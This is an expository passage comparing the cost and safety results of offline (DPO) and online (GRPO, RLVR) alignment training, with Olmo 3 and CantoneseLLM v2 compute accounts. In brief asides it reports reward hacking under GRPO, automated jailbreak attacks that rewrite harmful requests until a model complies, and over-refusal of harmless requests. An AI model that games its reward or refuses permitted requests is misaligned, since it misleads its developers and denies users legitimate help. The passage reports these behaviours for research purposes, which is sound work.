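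A fair test of quality has to change only the source of the answers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind came close to this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same loss for both kinds of training: IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the gap between the two answers in a pair towards a fixed target. In the offline runs, the model trained on a fixed set of pairs. In the online runs, the current model wrote the pairs and a preference model trained on the same fixed set chose the better answer, so these runs used no extra human judgements.

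Most of the trained models had 770 million parameters. In place of human raters, a preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the original data and judged the results. Tang and colleagues compared models that had drifted equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, and did not try to equalize compute.

Under both methods, quality first rose with drift, then fell as the models began to exploit errors in what they were optimizing. At a given drift, the online models generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, even though the offline runs were tuned more. The datasets covered summarization, helpfulness, chatbot comparisons and harmlessness. The gap between the best online and offline results was smaller for chatbot comparisons and for harmlessness, the only dataset that concerns safety.

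### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online model did better simply because it had seen a wider range of answers. They saved every pair of answers from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, and shuffling them slightly did no harm. With the pairs in random order, the new model did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chatbot data. The timing of the answers therefore mattered as well as their content, and a pair was most useful while the model was still likely to write something like it.

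Poor answers in the offline data did not seem to explain the gap between online and offline training. Even when the finished online model generated both answers in every pair, a model trained offline on those pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and remained far worse than the online model.

A third possible explanation is that offline models are less accurate at telling better answers from worse ones, which is in effect what DPO and IPO train them to do. Their accuracy on the training pairs peaked at about 70%, compared with 70–90% for separate preference models. But the more accurate offline models did not write better answers, and the online models, which wrote the best answers, identified the better answer in less than half of the original pairs.

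The gap also appeared when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO, which pushes two answers apart, with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better, except on the chatbot data. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online data did about as well as the online run, so the range of answers explains more of the gap than it did with IPO.

Finally, they increased the trained model to 3 and then 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed slowly, and the results do not show whether it would eventually close.

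Offline training worked better when the starting model wrote at least one answer in each pair. When both answers came from models very different from the starting model, good answers or a big difference between them did not help. A team that generates its own pairs once should therefore do better than a team that downloads them, but generating the pairs removes part of DPO's cost advantage.

### Weak regularization on old answers

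Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a more mathematical account. For a pair in which people preferred a to b, let

ρ = log( π(a)/π₀(a) ) − log( π(b)/π₀(b) )

with π and π₀ as in the derivation of DPO. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βρ), and near the start of training, where ρ is close to zero, it is approximately

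0.69 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term rewards a larger gap between the answers. The squared term penalizes that gap, which keeps the model near its starting point. If the current model generated both answers, the squared term on average pushes the parameters in the same direction as a KL penalty, which PPO applies explicitly.

If the reference model wrote the answers, this holds only at the beginning of training. Once the model has moved away from the reference, the squared term restrains it only on the stored answers. It also tends to lower the probability of both stored answers, and the lost probability can go to answers that nobody has compared. In a toy problem with four possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues found that the squared term and the KL penalty agreed when β was large but could push the model in opposite directions when β was very small.

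Their remedy is to multiply the loss for each pair by

( π(a)/π₀(a) ) · ( π(b)/π₀(b) )

with a cap to prevent extreme values. If each answer is now half as likely as it was at the start, the pair gets a quarter of its original weight. Nguyen and colleagues report that this reduces the late decline in quality, especially at small β, and adds very little compute.

Their account fits the experiment with shuffled data, since the model was unlikely to write most of the shuffled pairs at that point. But it is probably not the full explanation, because Tang and colleagues still found a gap on some datasets with the imitation loss, which has no squared term. Reweighting also only discounts old answers, so a model still has to generate new answers and have them scored to learn whether they are good.

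### Refreshing the answers from time to time

A developer can also generate new answers at intervals, as Meta did between its six rounds for Llama 3. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the interval. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with DPO on mathematics problems or ordinary chat requests, using one copy of the model to generate answers and training another copy on them. In the offline runs, they never updated the copy that generated answers. In the others, they updated it to match the copy being trained every 100, 10 or 5 steps, or at every step, which is fully online training.

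| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

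*The first two columns give the percentage of mathematics problems solved. The last two give scores on chat tests, with GPT-4 as judge for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.*

In mathematics, updating every 100 steps closed the whole gap between offline and online DPO on Math500 and about 90% of it on NuminaMath. On chat requests, that interval made training unstable. Updating every five steps closed 85% of the gap on AlpacaEval and 95% on Arena-Hard, while updating every ten steps closed 95% on AlpacaEval and 39% on Arena-Hard. GRPO did no better than online DPO on three of the four tests, so using recently generated answers seems to matter more than which online algorithm is used.

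Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure how much time this saves. The model still has to write new answers throughout training, so the number of operations hardly changes, and the time saved comes from less waiting. Between updates, the developer can generate the answers for 5 or 100 steps in large parallel batches, on separate machines if necessary, and the training chips don't have to stop for the slowest answer. A small team could instead use the same few chips to generate and train in turn, which would ease the memory problem.

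The offline runs in the table used answers from the starting model, the kind of data that worked best for Tang and colleagues. These runs still fell well short of the online runs, and a team that downloads pairs of answers written by unrelated models may fall further short.

Online training had side effects too. Answers to chat requests grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, although AlpacaEval corrects for length. Online training on chat requests alone also reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, but mixing in mathematics problems prevented this. The experiments used one starting model and did not test safety.

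### Harmful answers under DPO and online DPO

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on safety in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. They trained three base models, which had no prior safety training, on a public dataset of safety preferences, then gave them harmful prompts from three collections. Two automatic classifiers marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

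| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.1% | 28.0% | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.4% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.1% | 22.4% | 10.8% | 4.8% |

*Average share of answers marked unsafe.*

Online DPO was safer on all three models, by 3 to 9 percentage points. It switched to new answers only once per pass through the data, so it belongs with the periodic updates above, and the safety gain did not require fully online training. The size of the gain is uncertain. For the smaller Llama model, the average difference between DPO and online DPO is nearly 15 points when measured with one classifier and less than 3 with the other. The test also counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

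Deng and colleagues calculate that DPO needs twice as many operations as SFT, and that online DPO needs 688 times as many as SFT. Nearly all of the second figure comes from their assumption that each answer takes 256 passes over the full text, as if the model reprocessed everything each time it added a token. With the usual cache of intermediate results, generating an answer takes about as many operations as reading it once. With this correction and eight answers per prompt, their formula gives online DPO about 8 times as many operations as SFT, or 4 times as many as DPO. If generating is ten times slower per operation than training, as it nearly was in the long-answer runs described earlier, online DPO would take about 16 times as much chip time as DPO. This is close to the ratios of 14 in Tülu 3 and 11 at Nvidia.

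Deng and colleagues also propose a compromise. Small classifiers use the model's internal activations to estimate how safe each stored answer is, and DPO then treats each preference label as more or less certain based on those estimates. According to their tables, this closed about half of the gap to online DPO for the smaller Llama model, a third for the larger one and 60% for Qwen. They say it reduces computation by a factor of about 300. However, their method also begins by generating new answers, and they count only one pass for that step.

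### When online training has nothing safe to reinforce

Newer results on reasoning models are less favourable to online RL. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with ThinkSafe, which uses SFT to train a model on safe answers that the model itself has written. They measured harmful answers on three tests and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, on a fourth. Their safety error is the average of the four rates.

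| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% |

*Average safety error, including over-refusal.*

On Qwen3-8B, DPO had an error of 17.9%, so GRPO was only slightly safer than DPO, and simple imitation was much safer than both. On the two DeepSeek models GRPO beat ThinkSafe, but it raised the 8-billion-parameter version's refusals of harmless requests from 0.4% to 25.6% and lowered its average score on reasoning tests by more than four points. Under ThinkSafe that version refused 1.6%, and its reasoning score hardly changed. Four automated attacks, which rewrite a harmful request until the model complies, succeeded about 12% of the time against GRPO and 7% against ThinkSafe.

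The reason is that GRPO reinforces only the answers that score above their group's average. If every answer is unsafe and gets the same low score, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If each answer has a 50% chance of being safe, a group of eight has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe answers. That falls to 34% when each answer has a 5% chance of being safe, and to 8% when it has a 1% chance. In preliminary runs, Chen and colleagues found that half of all groups were entirely unsafe. Developers often add a term that rewards variety to keep the model exploring, but without a safety signal, that term only makes the unsafe answers more varied.

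As with rejection sampling, the developer then has to supply safe answers from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore extended GRPO by training the model to imitate a safe answer to harmful prompts and by using separate rewards for harmless ones. This reduced the error to 1.9% on Qwen3-8B and 6.3% on the larger DeepSeek model, compared with 4.5% and 19.1% for ThinkSafe. A team that can afford only SFT would thus lose little on Qwen3-8B but a lot on the DeepSeek model. Plain GRPO was the baseline they set out to beat, so they may have tuned it less thoroughly than their own method.

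*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that purely online methods, especially GRPO, did poorly on safety when used to train Qwen2.5 models. It links the failure to reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. Combining online and offline training worked better, although offline methods remained slightly ahead on the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

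Deng and colleagues may have found the opposite because their base models already gave safe answers to most of the prompts. Eight new answers would then often include both safe and unsafe ones, which online training needs.

### From lower scores to weaker safety

The claim that cheap methods leave open-weight models less safe depends on the assumption that a method with lower scores on mathematics and chat also produces weaker safeguards. These experiments only partly support that assumption. Online RL can go beyond existing data, which helps when a model has to find a new way to solve a problem. Teaching a model to refuse doesn't require this, because a developer can write example refusals or generate thousands with another model.

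Refusals may also be unusually easy to teach from stored answers. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out that safe and unsafe answers usually differ within the first few words. Its modified DPO, which gives more weight to the beginnings of answers, raised the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 45.2% to 82.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 78.3% to 87.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

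Changing only the order of the training data also helped. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) arranged DPO's data in stages and tested models from three families. Harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompts fell by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five attacks fell by 16.5 points, while over-refusal stayed near zero. For reasoning models, *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes a version of DPO that scores the safety of the reasoning and the final answer separately, and reports that it produced less unsafe reasoning and fewer unsafe answers than the other methods tested.

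The tests differ, so these gains are not directly comparable with the 3-to-9-point gap between DPO and online DPO. Still, they are at least as large, and none requires generating answers throughout training. A small team with a good DPO recipe could well produce a safer model than a richer team that runs GRPO without much care.

Two gaps in the evidence limit how far these findings generalize. The models in these safety comparisons have at most 14 billion parameters, while leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions. The tests also mostly measure whether a model refuses a harmful request in a single reply. Honesty over a long task, or restraint in a model that can run programs and send messages, is much harder to capture in a stored example, so online training may matter more for these behaviors. Chen and colleagues leave such long interactions to future work.

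None of these safety comparisons gave the methods equal budgets. At the ratios measured at Nvidia and in Tülu 3, one PPO run costs as much as 11 to 14 offline runs, so a team that trained offline could spend the savings on better data, repeated rounds of training or testing.

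## Olmo 3: a full account of one developer's compute

The ratios of 11 and 14 between PPO and offline training each compare one run with another. A developer also spends compute on pretraining and on all the trials before a final run, and hardly any developers publish those figures. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind Tülu 3, has published them for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that it released in late 2025 along with the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours and energy for each stage.

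Each size comes in a Think version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The final runs at 32 billion parameters took the following amounts of chip time.

| Part of training | GPU-hours | Relative to the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base shared by both versions | 1,120,912 | 100% |
| Post-training of Think | 96,561 | 8.6% |
| Post-training of Instruct | 7,128 | 0.6% |

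The base includes 18,070 GPU-hours of SFT on reasoning examples, because the institute built both versions on the resulting model. But that stage is post-training, and counting it as such raises the shares to 10.4% for Think and 2.3% for Instruct.

### GRPO with a program as the judge

Most of the post-training hours went to RLVR, for which the institute used a modified form of GRPO. GRPO replaces PPO's score-predicting network with a comparison within a group of answers.

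1. The current model writes a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. A program called a verifier scores each answer. For mathematics it gives 1 if the result matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. For code it runs tests, and for instruction following it checks constraints such as a word limit.
3. The developer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, which gives that answer's advantage:

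   A = r − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

4. Every token in the answer receives this advantage, and the developer updates the model with a clipped objective like PPO's.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to an equation and two are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the other six less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so Ettinger and colleagues discarded such groups and kept drawing prompts until the batch was full. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, they also tried each prompt eight times in advance and removed those the model solved more than 62.5% of the time.

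The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the deviation is 0.43, so an advantage of 0.75 becomes 1.73. If only one of the eight answers is correct, the deviation is 0.33 and that answer's advantage rises from 0.875 to 2.65. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves, so the institute left it out.

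It also dropped the KL penalty, so it didn't need a reference model. By the counting rules used earlier, generating a token and learning from it then takes 8N operations, compared with 12N when using a reward model and a reference model of the same size. Simple programs provided some of the rewards, but for ordinary chat prompts, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

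### Long answers and idle chips

Post-training Think took 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as post-training Instruct and 17 times as much energy (98,464 kilowatt-hours compared with 5,659). The main reason is that Think's training involved more text. Its rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens and could run to 32,768, and its RL run had more steps. Morrison and colleagues report that the chips doing the updates processed 18.7 billion tokens for Think, 33 times as many as the 564 million for Instruct.

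Generating those rollouts used 87% of the energy in Think's post-training, while updates used 12% and DPO 0.5%. Think and Instruct differ more in energy than in hours because generation makes up more of Think's hours (71%, compared with 40% for Instruct), and a chip draws about 600 watts during generation but averaged only 130 to 220 during updates.

The 17-fold energy gap leaves out the SFT stage that the two versions share. Counting that stage in full for each version reduces the gap to fourfold. A developer who wanted only Instruct could skip the shared stage, but in a test at 7 billion parameters, skipping it lowered the average score after Instruct's own SFT from 47.8 to 44.5.

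Answer length also affects how much more compute online RL takes than DPO. RL took 7 times as many GPU-hours as DPO for Instruct and 145 times as many for Think, so the ratios of 11 and 14 from older models do not hold for a model trained to reason at length.

For Think, the institute used 160 chips to generate answers and, at the same time, 64 to update the model. Generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it, so the 64 training chips sat idle about 75% of the time. Using fewer training chips was difficult because the model had to fit in their memory. The institute used the smallest arrangement it could get to work, though it suspects a better one exists. Adding chips for generation would help only partly, because a few very long answers can still delay a step.

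Much of the engineering effort therefore went into generation. Chips started a new answer as soon as an old one finished, and they received updated parameters mid-answer instead of waiting for every answer to finish. These changes and better handling of parallel work raised the speed in a benchmark from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. The newer software cut a 7-billion-parameter run from 15 days to 6. Even so, generation in the benchmark used only about 1% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, the bottom of the range Denain and Wu assumed for RL.

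### What the RL bought

Most of this RL went toward improving reasoning. Across both model sizes, the Think versions used 92% of the GPU-hours in the final RL runs. Their RL dataset had roughly 105,000 prompts and no safety category. Half of the prompts were mathematics or code, 29% tested precise instruction following and 20% were ordinary chat.

RL raised the larger Think model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, from 70.7 to 72.5. It also raised the score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows unfamiliar, checkable instructions, from 34.4 to 47.6. The institute then continued the run for three weeks on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 78.1 on AIME and 68.1 on IFBench. Some of the benefit was therefore in alignment, which in the broad sense includes following instructions.

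DPO, too, served mainly as capability training. The institute paired reasoning by a strong model with reasoning by a very weak one, and only 6% of the prompts concerned safety. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on ten tests was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RL added instead, and 74.1 with both. The scores come from a single evaluation, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, DPO alone did at least about as well as RL alone, and the final runs at that size used 286 GPU-hours for DPO and 9,760 for RL.

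On the institute's own safety tests, where higher is better, the larger Think model scored 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after RL. The three extra weeks of training raised this to 83.6. The reason is unclear, since the prompts did not target safety. Instruct scored 92.1 after SFT and 89.5 at the end, with far less post-training.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on two collections of harmful requests.

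| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

*Share of final answers that an AI judge marked as unsafe.*

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. This stage took 167 GPU-hours, and about 5% of its examples were safety prompts. The share of unsafe responses fell by about two-thirds on both tests. In the Think branch, DPO and nearly 10,000 GPU-hours of RL made the model slightly safer on one test and slightly less safe on the other.

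The results show that a developer can make large safety gains with a stage that uses very little of the total compute. They do not prove that SFT is the better way to make a reasoning model safe. Latif and colleagues warn that the two branches differ in their data and objectives. Instruct also answers without reasoning, and that alone may make its answers safer. When they switched on reasoning in four Qwen3 models without changing any parameters, the unsafe share rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

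### The trials before the final runs

All the final runs together, at both sizes, took 1.49 million GPU-hours. The whole project took 8.34 million, so 82.2% went to development.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
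| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| RL | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% |

Mid-training is a shorter phase that follows the main pretraining and uses text chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code. Pretraining and mid-training account for about three-quarters of the development hours, so the 82.2% figure does not measure trial and error in alignment. Post-training accounts for 21% of all hours, including development, compared with 9% of the hours in the final runs alone.

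The institute used about 34 GPU-hours on trials for every GPU-hour of final DPO training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, the four final DPO runs cost less than $4,000 and all the work on DPO cost about $135,000. Final RL training cost $230,000, and all the work on RL cost $2.8 million. Including development, RL took 21 times as many GPU-hours as DPO, compared with 59 times for the final runs alone. Counting only final runs therefore exaggerates the ratio between the methods, but it leaves out most of the money a developer saves by avoiding RL. Developers partly choose how much development to do, since cheaper runs allow more trials.

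These totals leave out another 4.9 million hours that the institute used on AMD chips at Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate synthetic data for SFT and DPO and to filter prompts for RL. These hours are not comparable with the others because the AMD chips are slower and draw about a third as much power. But Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs.

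### Two prices for the same model

The technical report gives a much lower price of $2.75 million. Ettinger and colleagues priced 1,024 chips running for 56 days, or about 1.38 million GPU-hours, at $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate covers the time from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the original 32-billion-parameter Think model, including crashes, some tuning and tests along the way. It leaves out the Instruct version, the later three weeks of RL, the data from Frontier and the smaller models on which the institute developed the recipe.

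At the same hourly price, the full 8.34 million GPU-hours would cost $16.7 million, six times as much. The lower figure is roughly the cost of applying a finished recipe to a model of this size. The higher figure also includes most of the work of finding that recipe, but again excludes the data from Frontier.

The exact amount of compute used in the extended run is uncertain because the two accounts differ. Three weeks on 224 chips come to about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 that Morrison and colleagues list for all of the larger Think model's final RL.

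The final runs' share of 17.8% falls within the range of about 10 to 23% of research compute spending that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Morrison and colleagues see this as independent support, but the support is loose because the companies' figures cover whole research programmes, including synthetic data and models they never released. Denain and Wu also measure spending rather than operations, and they point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. The companies' final runs would therefore make up a larger share of operations than of spending. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the share would be smaller, apparently by mistake.

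The similarity is still informative because OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly 300 times the estimate for Olmo 3. If a small developer also spends most of its compute on experiments, the price of a final run is a poor guide to the total budget a developer of any size needs.

### What a published recipe saves

The next developer can skip much of this work by downloading the 32-billion-parameter base, which saves 1.12 million GPU-hours, or $2.2 million at the same price, and comes with the reasoning SFT already done. The institute's notes on failures can also help other teams avoid repeating them. In one experiment, continuing SFT on the strong model's answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while using the same answers as the preferred halves of DPO pairs raised it to 72.9.

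Other researchers already use the institute's work in this way. *Prompt replay* (2026) tests a method for speeding up GRPO. It builds on the institute's RL code and uses the institute's mathematics prompts for some runs. The main experiments used 8 chips, or 12 when long answers from the Olmo dataset exceeded the available memory.

Tuning is harder to pass on to other developers. The institute developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger one with the same mixture of RL data. It still trained four SFT versions with different learning rates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, and merged two of them into the final model. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and a good value for one model can be wrong for another. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the institute's previous generation of models needed much higher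 learning rates than the institute had used on Llama 3.1 in its own Tülu 3 recipe. A new developer also has to test each candidate, and evaluation took 10 to 20% of the compute while the institute was developing Olmo 3's post-training on 7-billion-parameter models.

A recipe saves a developer less on online RL than on DPO, because they can reuse published preference pairs but have to generate new rollouts. Repeating the larger Think model's DPO run with the same pairs and settings would take 661 GPU-hours, or about $1,300. Repeating its RL stage would take 95,900 GPU-hours, or about $190,000, even if every setting worked the first time.

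The institute itself lacked the compute for all the RL it wanted, so it stopped the extended run after 2,300 steps, while performance was still improving, much as it had stopped Tülu 3's largest run early. RL experiments also took too much time and compute for it to test every dataset and algorithm, so it tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics. The published recipe therefore offers little guidance on using online RL for safety.

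Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up by copying. Published or leaked ideas help, but a developer still has to find out what works and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run, while the leaders keep advancing. Richer companies can also copy from poorer ones. Training on a stronger model's answers seems more effective and might reduce the compute needed severalfold, but Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to close a tenfold gap.

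That argument concerns the race to build the most capable model. A team that wants an existing model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests does not have to catch up with other developers, and much of what it needs is already public. Repeating all of Instruct's own post-training at 32 billion parameters, starting from the released SFT model, would take about 7,100 GPU-hours, or $14,000. Adapting the recipe to a different base model or another language would cost extra and, judging by the institute's ratio of trials to final runs, that extra cost could easily exceed the $14,000.

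## CantoneseLLM v2 and ScaleRL: reinforcement learning on a small and a large budget

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how four researchers, two of them at universities in Japan and Hong Kong, trained two open models to reason and answer in Cantonese, using about 2,500 GPU-hours of RL. A year earlier, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reported a study, done mainly at Meta, of how RL improves with compute. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and produced a training recipe called ScaleRL.

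The Cantonese team had to get RL running on the chips it could borrow, then find rewards and settings that produced a usable model. Researchers at Meta wanted to know which methods keep improving as budgets grow. Getting RL to run, tuning it well and finding out which methods scale are separate hurdles with very different costs.

### What the Cantonese team paid

The team started from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The larger one is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. After continuing pretraining on 784 million tokens, the team taught the models to follow instructions without further training. It subtracted the parameters of Qwen's base model from those of Qwen's chat model and added the difference, called a chat vector, to its own model. On tests of general knowledge, Cantonese and Hong Kong culture, the smaller merged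 model averaged 69.5, compared with 67.4 for Qwen's official version. The larger one averaged 74.4, compared with 76.3 for Qwen's.

A small team can thus inherit alignment training that a large company paid for, although Cheng and colleagues do not report testing whether the merged models still refused harmful requests. The merged models tended to reason in written Chinese, which is close to Mandarin, so the team trained them further with SFT, DPO and RLVR.

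| Stage | 8B | 30B | Both | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining (TPU chip-hours) | 103 | 199 | 302 | – |
| Chat vector | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| SFT | 47 | 107 | 154 | $308 |
| DPO | 14 | 115 | 129 | $258 |
| RLVR, released models | 441 | 1,256 | 1,697 | $3,394 |
| RLVR, failed attempts | – | 775 | 775 | $1,550 |

*GPU-hours on H100 chips, except for continued pretraining, which used Google's TPU chips. The price is the one used above for Olmo 3.*

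Including the failed attempts, RL took 2,472 GPU-hours, or about $4,900. An appendix lists 327 GPU-hours for continued pretraining, SFT and DPO together, which doesn't match the 283 for SFT and DPO plus 302 on TPUs. Since 327 is exactly 283 plus the 44 hours of the first RL step, the team may have added the wrong items. Either way, the released models' RL took five to six times as many hours as the stages it is compared with.

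The team had help with these costs. Google lent it TPUs through a research programme, Kyushu University provided the GPUs, and the company Votee AI paid the usage fees and the bills for commercial models. The commercial models did work that OpenAI had given to contractors for InstructGPT. For example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash made 243,400 judgements for each of the two models to build the DPO pairs. The GPU-hours don't include the compute used for these judgements.

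### A reward for the right language

SFT had lowered the smaller model's average score from 69.5 to 49.0 and the larger model's from 74.4 to 61.9, for different reasons. The team had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the smaller model's examples so that it could still answer without reasoning, and the model then left its reasoning blank in 64.5% of trial answers. The larger model still reasoned, but much more briefly, because the translated Cantonese examples it learned from were short.

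For the smaller model, DPO regained 10.2 points in 14 GPU-hours, and RL regained another 3.6 in 441 GPU-hours. For the larger model, DPO regained 2.3 points in 115 GPU-hours, and RL regained 9.0 in 1,256 GPU-hours. DPO helped the smaller model more. That model had stopped routinely reasoning, a behavior that is easy to demonstrate with preference pairs.

The RL reward combined correctness with language:

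R = m · g · (0.5 · task + 0.5 · form)

Here "task" measures whether the answer is right, and "form" scores the length and structure of the reasoning and answer. The factor g is 1 if the answer contains a proper reasoning section and 0 otherwise. The multiplier m is 1 for Cantonese in traditional characters and 0.1 for written Chinese. A correct, well-formed answer in written Chinese therefore scores 0.1, while a wrong but well-formed answer in Cantonese scores 0.5. If the team had averaged language with the other measures of form, the model could have stopped using Cantonese to get more answers right.

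The first RL step trained the models on school arithmetic, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. This took 11 GPU-hours ($22) for the smaller model and 33 GPU-hours ($66) for the larger. The larger model then wrote mostly in Cantonese even when a mathematics prompt asked for written Chinese. It had already reasoned in Cantonese on all eight sample prompts after SFT, so RL may have strengthened this tendency rather than created it. Still, a team can run RL and visibly change a model's behaviour for less than $100.

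### Waiting for the longest answers

The second step used far more compute. It covered six kinds of task, including mathematics, code and instruction following, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens. It took 430 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 1,223 for the larger one.

At each step the model generated 192 answers, and the update could not begin until the last one was finished. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the token limit. Generation took 770 seconds of a typical 889-second step. If the model generated every answer at the same speed, an answer of average length would be finished after about three minutes, and the chips would run for another ten minutes on a shrinking number of long answers.

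Many of the long answers also failed. In a trial before this step, 40% of the answers to coding problems reached the length limit without producing a program. Cheng and colleagues concluded that a higher limit would not help because the model's reasoning kept going without reaching an answer.

The same trial used substantial compute. The larger model attempted 13,225 prompts several times each so that the team could remove the 46% that it always or never solved, since these would have taught it nothing. This took about 97,000 answers, compared with 57,600 in the model's entire second RL step. The reported 1,697 hours equal the sum of the four training runs, so they appear to leave the trial out. The team could not afford to repeat the trial for the smaller model.

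### Fitting RL on borrowed or rented chips

The project nearly stopped before RL began because DPO on the larger model ran out of memory on 16 chips. The team obtained 32 chips on a day when the university's shared cluster was unusually free, and never got that many again.

The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for RL on the same model. With LoRA, 8 chips were enough for the arithmetic step and 16 for the longer one. Renting 16 chips for the 76 hours of the longer run would cost about $2,400 at $2 an hour per chip, so a group without a cluster could pay for it from a modest grant. LoRA could do little to shorten the run, though, because generating answers took 87% of the time.

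LoRA also made the run harder to tune. RL systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The team left a standard correction switched off in its first attempt at the longer run, and it links that attempt's instability to this mismatch under LoRA.

That attempt looked successful by the usual measure, reward on held-out prompts, which reached 0.492, higher than in any later run. But its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, fell by 82%. When a model writes nearly the same answer every time, GRPO has little to compare. The second attempt used the correction and was stable, but entropy still fell by 54%. The third ran out of memory after two steps.

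For the fourth run, the team changed the learning rate and raised PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.20 to 1.27. The higher limit lets a helpful token's probability rise by 27%, instead of 20%, before clipping takes effect, so rare but useful tokens can become more likely. Entropy rose by 28%, and the run completed its 300 steps.

The failures made up 31% of the team's RL hours, compared with the 92% that the Allen Institute used to develop RL for Olmo 3. The team's share was lower because it lacked compute. Apart from debugging, it ran each post-training stage only once per model and did not test a range of settings, so nobody knows how much better the models could have been.

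### An Indic model with a small RL bill

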